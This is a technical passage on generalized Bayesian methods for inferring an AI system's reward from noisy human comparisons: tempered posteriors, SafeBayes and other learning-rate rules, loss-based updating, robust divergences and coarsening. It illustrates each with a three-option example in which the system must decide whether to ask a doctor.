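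This happens because an average of many curves can have a lower log-loss than the closest single distribution in the model. Suppose the posterior covers many complex curves that all pass close to (0, 0) but disagree elsewhere. Their averaged prediction is narrow at X = 0 and wide at other values of X, like the real noise. No single curve in the model can predict this way, because each has the same variance everywhere. Bayes' rule therefore gives more weight to collections of complex curves whose average does. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call this hypercompression in the published version of their paper.

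This is consistent with the concentration theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart, but it shows that the conditions of such theorems can fail in a standard model. Grünwald and van Ommen note that these conditions are much stronger than those a correct model needs. They also tested Bayesian ridge regression, which uses one large model with a prior that pulls its coefficients towards zero. Its posterior eventually reached the closest distribution, but needed far more data than a correct model would have.

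A smaller η gives more weight to the prior, which favours simple curves, so the posterior stays near the flat line. For 100 points, Grünwald and van Ommen's method gave η ≈ 0.4, and the resulting curve was close to correct.

This regression example and the three-option example both involve unequal noise. In the regression, the closest distribution is right about everything the analyst wants to know, and tempering helps the posterior reach it. In the three-option example, the closest reward puts the options in the wrong order, and the ordinary posterior already reaches it quickly.

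### How SafeBayes picks η

Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with the SafeBayes algorithm, which starts from a list of candidates such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For each candidate, it goes through the data in order. At each observation, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, calculates the log-loss of predicting the new one with each parameter value, and averages these losses over the posterior. It then adds up the averages and selects the candidate with the smallest total, taking the largest candidate if there is a tie.

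SafeBayes works because it averages the log losses over the posterior, whereas an ordinary Bayesian method would average the predictions first and then take the logarithm. Suppose a posterior gives equal probability to two rewards, and the model predicts that a woman will choose tea with probability 90% under one and 10% under the other. If she chooses tea, the averaged prediction of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while the two separate losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20. If both rewards had predicted 50%, the loss would have been 0.69 by either method. SafeBayes therefore penalizes a posterior spread over parameters that disagree, even when their averaged prediction is good. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, choosing η by the averaged prediction tended to give values close to 1, and the predictions did not improve.

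In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, SafeBayes had much lower squared error than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and was hardly worse when the model was right. It also beat cross-validation and AIC, a standard criterion for choosing among models. They say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause such problems. They add that someone who cares only about log-loss has no reason to temper, since the ordinary posterior already has low log-loss, which leads it away from the right line.

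Bradley–Terry comparisons with known features are a form of logistic regression, which *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) covers. The paper proves that tempered posteriors with suitable values of η concentrate around the best approximation within the model, even when the assumed noise is badly wrong, provided the real distribution has exponential tails. For reward inference, that approximation is the closest reward. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can handle some misspecification problems.

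### Four rules compared

Several other rules for choosing η have different aims. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four of them on the same simulated data:

- SafeBayes minimizes the sum of averaged losses described above.
- Holmes and Walker's rule (2017) matches information gains. It chooses η so that an update on real data is expected to move the tempered posterior as far from the prior as an ordinary update would if the model were correct.
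- Lyddon, Holmes and Walker's rule (2019) matches the tempered posterior to the distribution of estimates from randomly reweighted data. In large samples, this gives η = tr(VD⁻¹V)/tr(V), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
- Syring and Martin's rule (2019) aims directly at coverage. It resamples the data, computes a tempered credible set from each resampled dataset, and counts how often the sets contain the original estimate. It raises η if this happens too often and lowers it if it happens too rarely.

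Wu and Martin first tested the rules on normal data with a wrong assumed standard deviation σ. If the true value is σ*, the ideal η is (σ/σ*)². The rules of Lyddon and colleagues and of Syring and Martin came close to this ideal and reached 95% coverage throughout. The other two rules did well only when the error was mild. Holmes and Walker's rule does poorly with larger errors because it takes the square root of a ratio of information gains, which keeps its large-sample η at or above σ/σ* when σ is too small. With σ* = 5 and σ = 1, it gives an η of at least 0.2 when the ideal is 0.04, so coverage cannot exceed about 62%.

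The next test was a linear regression with four coefficients, in which the size of the noise depended on one predictor. In the most severe version, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 for the middle 90% of that predictor's values, 0.01 below this range and 1 above it. Here the closest coefficients are still the true ones, so coverage depends mainly on the width of the posterior.

The last test, which used logistic regression, is more like reward inference. Patients report whether they feel a treatment worked, and the analyst estimates how much a measurement such as blood pressure has to improve before they tend to say yes. The real probability of a yes does not follow a logistic curve, so the threshold inferred from the closest logistic curve is wrong. The table gives the average η and the coverage of 95% sets for the severe version of both tests, with 400 observations each.

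| Rule | η in the linear regression | Coverage | η in the logistic regression | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.53 | 95% | 0.82 | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 84% | 0.89 | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 81% | 1.00 | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 69% | 0.95 | 24% |

In the linear regression, only Syring and Martin's rule gave reliable coverage. The rule of Lyddon and colleagues gave learning rates above 1, which narrowed a posterior that was already too narrow. With 100 observations, the learning rate averaged 2.45 and coverage fell to 38%. The rule's formula combines all directions into one number, so it can fail to account for the directions in which the posterior is most overconfident. It also needs good estimates of V and D.

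None of the four rules worked in the logistic regression. Coverage was 73% to 75% with 100 patients and fell to 23% to 29% with 400, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong threshold. The rules barely reduced η, and Wu and Martin conclude that the misspecification was too severe for tempering to overcome. In the same setting, coverage rose to about 95% when they replaced the likelihood with a loss defined directly on the threshold and chose η by Syring and Martin's rule.

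Syring and Martin's rule thus has the best record when the closest parameter is also the right one. Wu and Martin note that the rule still lacks a formal proof. Like SafeBayes, it also requires computing many posteriors for every candidate η.

### The rules applied to the three-option example

The learning rate stays close to 1 in the three-option example, where the closest reward is wrong, as the logistic regression suggested. With the example's values of V and D, the formula of Lyddon and colleagues gives η ≈ 1.02. In large samples, Syring and Martin's rule gives about 0.99 when applied to a joint 95% credible set for the rewards of A and B, and 0.96 when applied only to B's lead over A.

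Holmes and Walker's rule gives a learning rate of exactly 1 for any set of Bradley–Terry comparisons if the prior treats r and −r as equally likely. Under such a prior, either answer to a question produces the same information gain by their measure, so the real choice probabilities cancel out of the formula and the learning rate is 1 whatever the noise.

SafeBayes would also favour values of η close to 1 in large samples. Once the posterior is approximately normal, its spread adds about 1/(ηi) nats to the averaged loss at the i-th comparison in this example. This penalty is smallest at η = 1, the highest candidate. A much lower η would reduce the total loss only if the posterior failed to concentrate, as it did in the polynomial regression.

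With any of these values, the typical interval excludes the true order after 245 to 265 comparisons, almost exactly as in the ordinary posterior. The rules are working as intended, since the ordinary posterior already has nearly the right width for uncertainty about the closest reward and needs little correction. A rule could respond to the wrong order of A and B only if it used some information about the true reward, such as the doctor's opinion, and none of the four does.

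### Inferring η from held-out data

It might seem natural to put a prior on η and infer it together with the reward, as with β. For choices, this fails in a simple way. Every observed choice has a probability below 1, and raising it to a smaller power brings it closer to 1. The joint likelihood is therefore always highest at η = 0, where the data have no influence at all. Dividing by a normalizing term would prevent this, but in the Bradley–Terry model

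q^η / [q^η + (1 − q)^η] = σ(η ln(q/(1 − q)))

With q = σ(βr), the right side is σ(ηβr). The system would then be inferring β under another name.

In *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) avoid the problem by splitting the data. For each value of η, they compute a tempered posterior from the training part, and they use the held-out part to update a prior on η. The pooled version of their method scores each η by the probability that the tempered posterior assigns to the whole held-out dataset, while the product version scores each held-out observation separately.

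With plenty of held-out data, the pooled version gives the most weight to the η at which the tempered posterior has the highest density at the closest parameter value. For a single parameter with a flat prior, this is the η that makes the posterior's standard deviation equal to the actual distance between the training estimate and that closest value. The product version is designed for good predictions instead. Its posterior for η usually narrows as the held-out data grow, while the pooled version's stays spread out. Lee and colleagues report that the method helped in both the simulated examples and a large text-analysis problem.

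Held-out choices from the same person still share the errors of the training choices. In the three-option example, the pooled version could find the right distance to the closest reward, but not the distance between the closest reward and the true reward.

### Predictions that hardly depend on η

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that the η that gives the best predictions is poorly defined once the sample is moderately large. As the posterior concentrates, its averaged predictions approach those of the maximum-likelihood estimate for every η within a fixed positive range. This holds even if the model is misspecified. In their simulations with normal data, prediction error was almost flat over a wide range of η, and selecting η by leave-one-out cross-validation gave very unstable values.

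The same happens in the three-option example after 1,000 comparisons:

| η | Predicted chance that A beats B | Posterior probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 40.9% | 11% |

The two predictions are almost identical, but the system with η = 0.1 assigns about 2,000 times as much probability to A being better. This difference determines whether the system asks the doctor, but no realistic test of predictive accuracy would reveal it.

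Small samples are an exception. A person who chooses tea 70% of the time has a 2.7% chance of choosing coffee on all of her first three visits. If she does, the maximum-likelihood prediction is that she will never choose tea, and any posterior that keeps some influence from the prior does better. McLatchie and colleagues found that η could still affect predictions of such yes-or-no outcomes with 100 observations.

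McLatchie and colleagues also point out that tempering cannot correct predictions that are wrong because the model is wrong. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, propose applying the power to the prediction instead. They keep the ordinary posterior, raise each predicted probability density to the power η, average over the posterior and rescale the result. With this method, η can still adjust the spread of the predictions after the posterior has concentrated. For two options, this amounts to predicting with a different β after inferring the reward. That could correct overconfident predictions but would not change the inferred order of A and B.

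### A predictive check that cannot identify η

Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, suggest a rule that takes less computation. They draw parameters from the tempered posterior, simulate new datasets from the untempered model, and compare how well the simulated and the real data fit. They select the smallest η at which the real data do not fit significantly worse than the simulated data at the 10% level. They developed the rule for a model of how word meanings change over time, for which other methods took too much computation. The rule improved predictions in all their examples, but they describe the work as exploratory and say that cases where the rule fails are easy to construct.

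Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, shows that the check cannot identify the learning rate η in linear regression with normal errors, known error variance and a flat prior. The check gives exactly the same p-value for every η, so it accepts every candidate or rejects them all. Changing η changes how widely the parameters used for the simulations are spread, but each simulated dataset fits its own parameters equally well on average, wherever those parameters lie. The posterior mean, which the check uses for the real data, doesn't depend on η either.

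If the variance is unknown and has a standard uninformative prior, the p-value depends on η, the number of observations and the number of coefficients, but not on the data, so the analyst could work out the selected η before collecting data. It is usually the smallest candidate. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, the rule always selected η = 0.1, and its 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of new observations. They were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as the intervals from η = 1, even when the model was correct.

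Informative priors make the p-value depend on the data again, but Le argues that this comes more from conflict between the prior and the data than from error in the model. The proofs don't cover Bradley–Terry comparisons, whose errors are not normal. For regressions close to the cases they do cover, Le recommends calculating the p-values for all candidates before fitting the model, and using another rule if none falls below the 10% threshold.

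## Other losses, and posteriors that stop narrowing

A fixed learning rate η doesn't change the closest reward because, as Wu and Martin point out, multiplying a loss by a constant leaves its minimizer the same. A system whose human model may be wrong can also replace the log-loss, so that the posterior settles on a different reward, or lower η as the data grow, so that the posterior never narrows to a single reward.

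### Updating beliefs with a loss

In *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) argue that people can update their beliefs about a parameter θ with only a prior and a loss l(θ, x), without a full model of how the data arise. The loss measures how badly a value of θ fits an observation x. The target is the θ with the lowest expected loss under the true data distribution. With the loss |θ − x|, for example, the target is the median of that distribution.

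Bissiri and colleagues assume that some rule turns the loss and the prior into a posterior, and they place five conditions on it:

- Updating on one observation and then another gives the same posterior as updating once on the sum of their losses.
- Ruling out some parameter values before the update gives the same posterior as ruling them out afterwards.
- Raising the loss of some values, while leaving the others alone, lowers the probability of the values whose loss rose.
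- A loss that is the same for every value leaves the prior unchanged.
- Adding a constant to the loss makes no difference.

They prove that when θ has three possible values, the only rule that meets these conditions multiplies the prior by exp(−loss). They then argue that the rule should not depend on how many values θ can take. The exponential comes from the first condition, which requires that adding losses have the same effect as multiplying weights. The units of the loss are arbitrary, so the analyst must also choose a weight η. The result is the generalized Bayes posterior, prior × exp(−η × total loss).

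A second derivation treats the choice of a posterior as a decision. Each candidate distribution ν has a cost:

η × (average total loss under ν) + KL(ν, prior)

This objective equals the KL divergence from ν to the generalized Bayes posterior, plus a term that doesn't involve ν. The generalized Bayes posterior therefore minimizes it.

With the log-loss and η = 1, the rule is Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues regard the posterior as valid even when the model is wrong, but as a belief about θ†. A system that wants the true reward needs a loss whose minimizer is closer to it. The odds argument carries over, with the expected loss L in place of the KL divergence:

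log posterior odds of r against s ≈ log prior odds + ηn × [L(s) − L(r)]

The framework can also use information that has no probability model. In an example from Bissiri and colleagues, an expert says that θ is close to zero, which an analyst could represent by the loss wθ². In the three-option example, a doctor's statement that A is better could add a loss of w to every reward that ranks B first. After 1,000 comparisons, the ordinary posterior's odds against A are about 20,000 to 1, so w would have to exceed ln 20,000, or about 10, to reverse them. The framework does not determine how large w should be.

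### Counting wrong predictions

The choice-error loss is 1 if a reward ranks the rejected option above the chosen one, and 0 otherwise. In the three-option example, people choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. The order A, B, C therefore averages 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.90 errors per round of three questions.

| Order, best first | Average errors per round |
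|---|---|
| A, B, C (true) | 0.90 |
| B, A, C | 1.00 |
| B, C, A | 1.20 |
| A, C, B | 1.80 |
| C, A, B | 2.00 |
| C, B, A | 2.10 |

Under the choice-error loss, the true order has the lowest expected loss, so the posterior concentrates on it. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C differ only in their prediction for A against B, so only direct comparisons of A with B can distinguish them. B's success against C is evidence only that B is better than C, whereas under the log-loss it also counted as evidence that B is better than A.

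The mix of questions also matters less. On every pair, most choices favour the better option, so the true order makes the fewest errors on each pair and therefore on any mix of all three. If the system never asks for a choice between A and B, the two leading orders tie and the posterior keeps their prior odds. In the same situation, the Bradley–Terry model rated B about seven times as good as A.

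Charles Manski introduced the corresponding point estimate in 1975, in *Maximum Score Estimation of the Stochastic Utility Model of Choice*. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the maximum score estimator picks the weights that correctly predict the most choices. For choices between two options, it needs only that people choose the better option more than half the time on every question, and that the questions vary enough to tell different weights apart. The noise can have any shape and differ between questions. The estimator also needs no condition on the distribution of feature differences like the one that let a logistic fit find the right direction under a wrong noise curve.

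### What the choice-error loss gives up

The most obvious loss is information about the size of the reward differences. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same predictions as rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0. Suppose the system can either show the short answer B or try to load the detailed answer A, with a 40% chance that the faulty answer C appears instead. Under the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, trying to load A has an expected reward of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than B's 1. But if the prior spreads B's reward evenly between 0 and 2, the system will give a 60% probability to the gamble being better than B, however many ordinary comparisons it sees. Asking the person to choose between the gamble and B would help, because their choice would show whether B's reward is likely to be above or below 1.2. With weighted features, a wide range of questions can reveal the relative sizes of rewards, and the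 maximum score estimator recovers the ratios between weights.

Learning is also slower. In the three-option example, the true order leads in 95% of datasets only after about 800 comparisons, whereas a system that knew the real noise level for each pair would need about 420. With continuous features the difference grows with the sample, because the error in the maximum score weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) rather than n^(−1/2), as Kim and Pollard proved in 1990. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data instead of four. If the weights are off by a small amount δ, their predictions differ from those of the true weights on a share of questions proportional to δ. The options in those questions are almost equally good, so the true weights' expected advantage on each is also proportional to δ. Over n questions, the total advantage is about nδ², while random variation is about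 √(nδ). The two are equal when δ is about n^(−1/3), which gives the slower rate.

Minimizing the number of errors is also hard to do efficiently, because there are about 3.6 million ways to order ten options and the loss is not convex. Machine-learning systems often use a convex substitute, such as the hinge loss, which is zero if the chosen option's reward exceeds the rejected option's by at least 1 and otherwise equals the shortfall. In the three-option example, the hinge loss is lowest at rewards of 1, 1 and 0, which is better than putting B first but makes A and B equal.

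The most serious weakness is that bias can make the majority choose wrongly. If people disliked long answers enough to choose A over B only 45% of the time, the order B, A, C would make 0.90 errors per round and the true order 1.00, so the posterior would concentrate on the wrong order. The same would happen with the biased labels of Horter and colleagues, which favoured the wrong answer three times out of four.

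### A belief or a decision rule

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, dispute the claim that any loss can update a belief. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) sets a high standard for that claim by requiring analysts who use the general update to be prepared to offer betting odds based on their posterior. McAlinn and Takanashi argue that a loss-based posterior is a belief in the usual Bayesian sense only if it equals the posterior from some likelihood. Otherwise, they argue, it is a decision rule that spreads weight over parameter values to balance their loss against a penalty for departing from the prior.

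They test whether a loss corresponds to a likelihood by adding up exp(−η × loss) over all possible observations. If the total is the same for every parameter value, dividing exp(−η × loss) by it gives a likelihood that produces the same posterior as the loss. If the total varies, no likelihood produces that posterior.

The choice-error loss passes this test. Each question has two possible answers. Any reward that ranks the options, with no ties, predicts one of them and gets the other wrong, so the total is always 1 + exp(−η). The implied human model says that the person picks the better option with probability

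1/(1 + exp(−η)) = σ(η)

however large the difference in reward. Changing the loss therefore amounts to changing the human model. The new model is also wrong, since people's accuracy in the example differs between pairs, but its closest reward puts the options in the right order.

Under this reading, η is the log of the factor by which one more choice of A over B multiplies the odds. Bissiri and colleagues suggest that analysts can set the weight by deciding how far a particular observation should shift the odds. If the factor should be 1.5, η is ln 1.5, or 0.41, and the implied accuracy is 60%.

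A poor choice of η makes the posterior overconfident even though its target is right. The true order disagrees with 30% of answers overall, so a system that fitted one η to all of them would set it to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose it sees 300 comparisons, including 100 between A and B. In about 3% of such datasets, B wins at least 55 of those 100. At 55 wins, the system favors the wrong order by 4,800 to 1. With η = 0.2, which matches the real 55% accuracy on that pair, the odds would be 7 to 1.

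Most other losses fail the test. A tempered Bradley–Terry likelihood with η below 1 fails because q^η + (1 − q)^η depends on the predicted probability q. McAlinn and Takanashi draw two consequences for posteriors built from losses that fail. First, the analyst sets the posterior's scale through η, which no probability model fixes. Someone who cared only about expected loss would put all the weight on the best parameter value, so any remaining spread comes from the penalty for leaving the prior. This matters for a system that uses the posterior's width to decide whether a question is worth asking. Second, analysts cannot choose between losses by comparing the normalizing constants of their posteriors, because adding a term that depends only on the data to a loss leaves the posterior unchanged but can multiply its normalizing constant by any factor.

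The disagreement is partly about words, since both papers arrive at the same formula and justify it by a form of coherence. But a system that treats the posterior's probabilities as betting odds needs a reason to trust their size, and the five conditions of Bissiri and colleagues don't provide one.

### Robust divergences

Another family of losses reduces the influence of observations that the model finds very improbable. Its best-known member is the density-power loss, which statisticians also call the β-loss. That β has nothing to do with the noise level of the Boltzmann model, so the robustness parameter is written γ here. In the form that Lee and colleagues use, with q₁ and q₂ as the predicted probabilities of the two answers to a question and q as the one for the answer actually given, the loss is

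−q^(γ−1)/(γ − 1) + (q₁^γ + q₂^γ)/γ

As γ approaches 1, this loss becomes the log-loss up to a constant. At γ = 2, its expected value is the squared difference between the real and predicted probabilities, plus a term that doesn't depend on the reward. Unlike η, the parameter γ changes which reward fits best. Lee and colleagues infer η and γ together from held-out data.

The log-loss of a single answer has no upper limit, but at γ = 2 the loss always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In the two-reward example, the system assumed a careful chooser, so each choice of Y was strong evidence against the true reward, "X better by 1". The table shows how often the person can pick Y before each loss favours the false reward, "Y better by 0.02".

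| Loss | Highest share of Y choices at which the true reward still wins |
|---|---|
| Log-loss at the assumed β = 5 | 14.5% |
| Density-power loss with γ = 2 | 26.6% |
| Choice-error loss | 50% |

Suppose the person is a careful chooser, but a child sharing the account gives 40% of the answers at random. The system then records Y about 20% of the time. The posterior settles on the false reward under the log-loss, and on the true one under the density-power loss with γ = 2. Robust divergences resist this kind of contamination, in which most answers follow the assumed model and a minority come from another source and look very improbable under the true reward. In the original example, where the person picks Y 47.5% of the time, the density-power loss fails and only the choice-error loss favours the true reward.

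Unequal noise is a different problem. The error comes from how the consistency of answers varies across pairs, so there is no separate group of bad answers to discount. In the three-option example, the closest reward gives even the least expected answer, C over B, a probability of 19%. Setting γ = 2 gives rewards of 1.06 for A, 1.31 for B and 0 for C. B's lead over A falls from 0.37 to 0.25, but the order is still wrong. Setting γ = 3 gives the same rewards, because for two-option questions the two expected losses differ only by a constant factor and a constant term.

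### The coarsened posterior

A system can also keep its human model and log-loss but stop assuming that the data came exactly from that model. Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, imagine an ideal dataset that follows the model under the true parameter, and treat the observed dataset as a slightly distorted version of it. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the ideal data being close to the observed data, rather than equal to it as in an ordinary posterior.

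They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the observed and ideal frequencies. Since the analyst rarely knows how large the distortion is, they give the permitted distance R an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The probability that R exceeds a distance d is then exp(−αd). In a large sample, the ideal frequencies almost equal the probabilities that the model predicts, so d is close to K(θ), the divergence of parameter value θ. This gives

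coarsened posterior ≈ prior × exp(−α K(θ))

An ordinary posterior has n in place of α, so it keeps narrowing as data arrive, whereas the coarsened posterior stops.

Smaller samples need a correction because the ideal frequencies also vary by chance. Their variance is proportional to 1/n, and the permitted distortion adds a variance proportional to 1/α. The combined precision is that of 1/(1/n + 1/α) observations, or αn/(α + n). Analysts can therefore approximate the coarsened posterior by tempering with

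η = α/(α + n)

This η is close to 1 when n is much smaller than α, and close to α/n when n is much larger. It falls fast enough as n grows that the data never count for more than α observations, whereas with a fixed η they eventually would.

The table shows the probability that A is better than B in the three-option example with α = 100, assuming that B's estimated lead equals its value in the closest reward.

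| Comparisons | Effective comparisons | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 11% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.005% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 99 | practically 0% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0% | 11% |

The coarsened posterior still favours the wrong order, but it never becomes more certain than an ordinary posterior is after 100 comparisons. So however much data arrives, asking the doctor is still worth a penalty of 0.005, and the system still accepts a correction from a doctor it expects to err once in 100 answers. Asking stays worthwhile for any α below about 170.

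In an early version of the paper, Miller and Dunson (2015) also consider a fixed limit on the distance. In large samples, the posterior is then the prior restricted to the parameter values within that limit. With a limit of 0.12, a system in the three-option example would keep the best rescaling of the true reward, which has a divergence of 0.117, and only its prior could lead it to prefer B's closest reward to that rescaling. With a limit below 0.059, no reward would be within the limit.

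Miller and Dunson describe coarsening as valid Bayesian inference from limited information. This is consistent with the tempered approximation failing the test of McAlinn and Takanashi, because many different observed datasets can be close to the same ideal one, so the probabilities of being close to each of them need not add up to 1.

### Choosing α and the cost of a correct model

The simplest way to choose α is from the expected size of the distortion. Miller and Dunson's example tests whether a coin-like process succeeds exactly 50% of the time. If a distortion might shift the observed rate by ε, the divergence is about 2ε², which suggests α = 1/(2ε²). For ε = 0.02, α is 1,250. If the observed rate then settles at 51%, an ordinary posterior eventually gives the 50% hypothesis almost no probability. By their formula, the coarsened posterior still gives it about 96% with unlimited data.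 At an observed rate of 56%, that probability falls to about 0.3%, so the method can still detect shifts much larger than ε.

To apply this rule to rewards, we need to estimate how badly the human model fits under the true reward. In the three-option example, that divergence is at least 0.117, which gives an α of about 8.5. Unlimited data would then carry less weight than nine comparisons, and the posterior probability that A is better would be about 36%. The system could instead set α from the misfit of the closest reward, which it can observe. That misfit is 0.059 here, which would give an α of 17 and leave the posterior too confident. When a wrong reward fits perfectly, as it did for the household robot, the system would observe no misfit and would not coarsen at all.

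A second method plots the posterior's fit to the data against the complexity of the models it favours, for a range of α. Miller and Dunson look for a bend in the curve beyond which extra complexity does little to improve the fit. The method suits problems such as choosing the number of clusters in a dataset, where an ordinary posterior keeps adding clusters as data accumulate. It does not help in the three-option example, because every reward there has the same complexity.

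In the most convincing experiment, Miller and Dunson grouped blood cells into populations, using 12 datasets that experts had already sorted by hand. They chose α = 200 because it gave the best agreement with the experts on six of the datasets, and then tested it on the other six. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.45 to 0.62 for the ordinary posterior and from 0.67 to 0.998 for the coarsened one. In one dataset with 23,377 cells, the experts found three populations and the ordinary posterior typically found 13. The best α varied between datasets, however. Raising it to 500 improved agreement from 0.67 to 0.94 on the dataset where the coarsened posterior had scored lowest.

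The equivalent for rewards would be to calibrate α, like the noise level, on tasks with a known reward. This works only if the human model is as wrong in the new task as it was in the calibration tasks.

These results also depend on the kind of error. Coarsening gave a better estimate of the number of clusters because the ordinary posterior was using extra clusters to fit small distortions. Miller and Dunson say that, for a given level of complexity, coarsening leaves the bias of parameter estimates about the same. The wrong order of A and B is a bias of this kind, so coarsening makes the posterior less certain of the order but doesn't correct it.

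If the human model is correct, the added doubt has no benefit. Suppose the system at the vending machine correctly assumes β = 0.5 but uses α = 100. After a million visits, its 95% interval for how much the woman prefers tea would still be about 0.84 to 2.55, the same as an ordinary posterior's after 100 visits. Over the same million visits, the ordinary posterior's interval would have narrowed to 1.69 to 1.70. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that any coarsening is a disadvantage when the model is exactly right, but they expect some coarsening to help in most applications because models almost never are.

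### Evidence from inferred rewards

There is little direct evidence on how well these methods work for reward inference. Bissiri and colleagues illustrate theirs with cancer survival and clustering, Miller and Dunson with cell populations and time series, and Lee and colleagues with simulated data and the meanings of words in texts.

Some of the closest evidence comes from other yes-or-no data. Bissiri and colleagues cite Jiang and Tanner (2008), who found that a loss-based posterior can outperform an ordinary one at choosing variables for classification when a logistic model is wrong. In Wu and Martin's simulated treatment study, a loss defined directly on the threshold restored coverage. Both results support choosing a loss to suit the problem, but neither involves a system that acts on what it infers or chooses its own questions.

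The adjusted loss of Horter and colleagues is more relevant, but their method produces a single reward estimate, so it doesn't show whether a loss-based posterior would have the right width.
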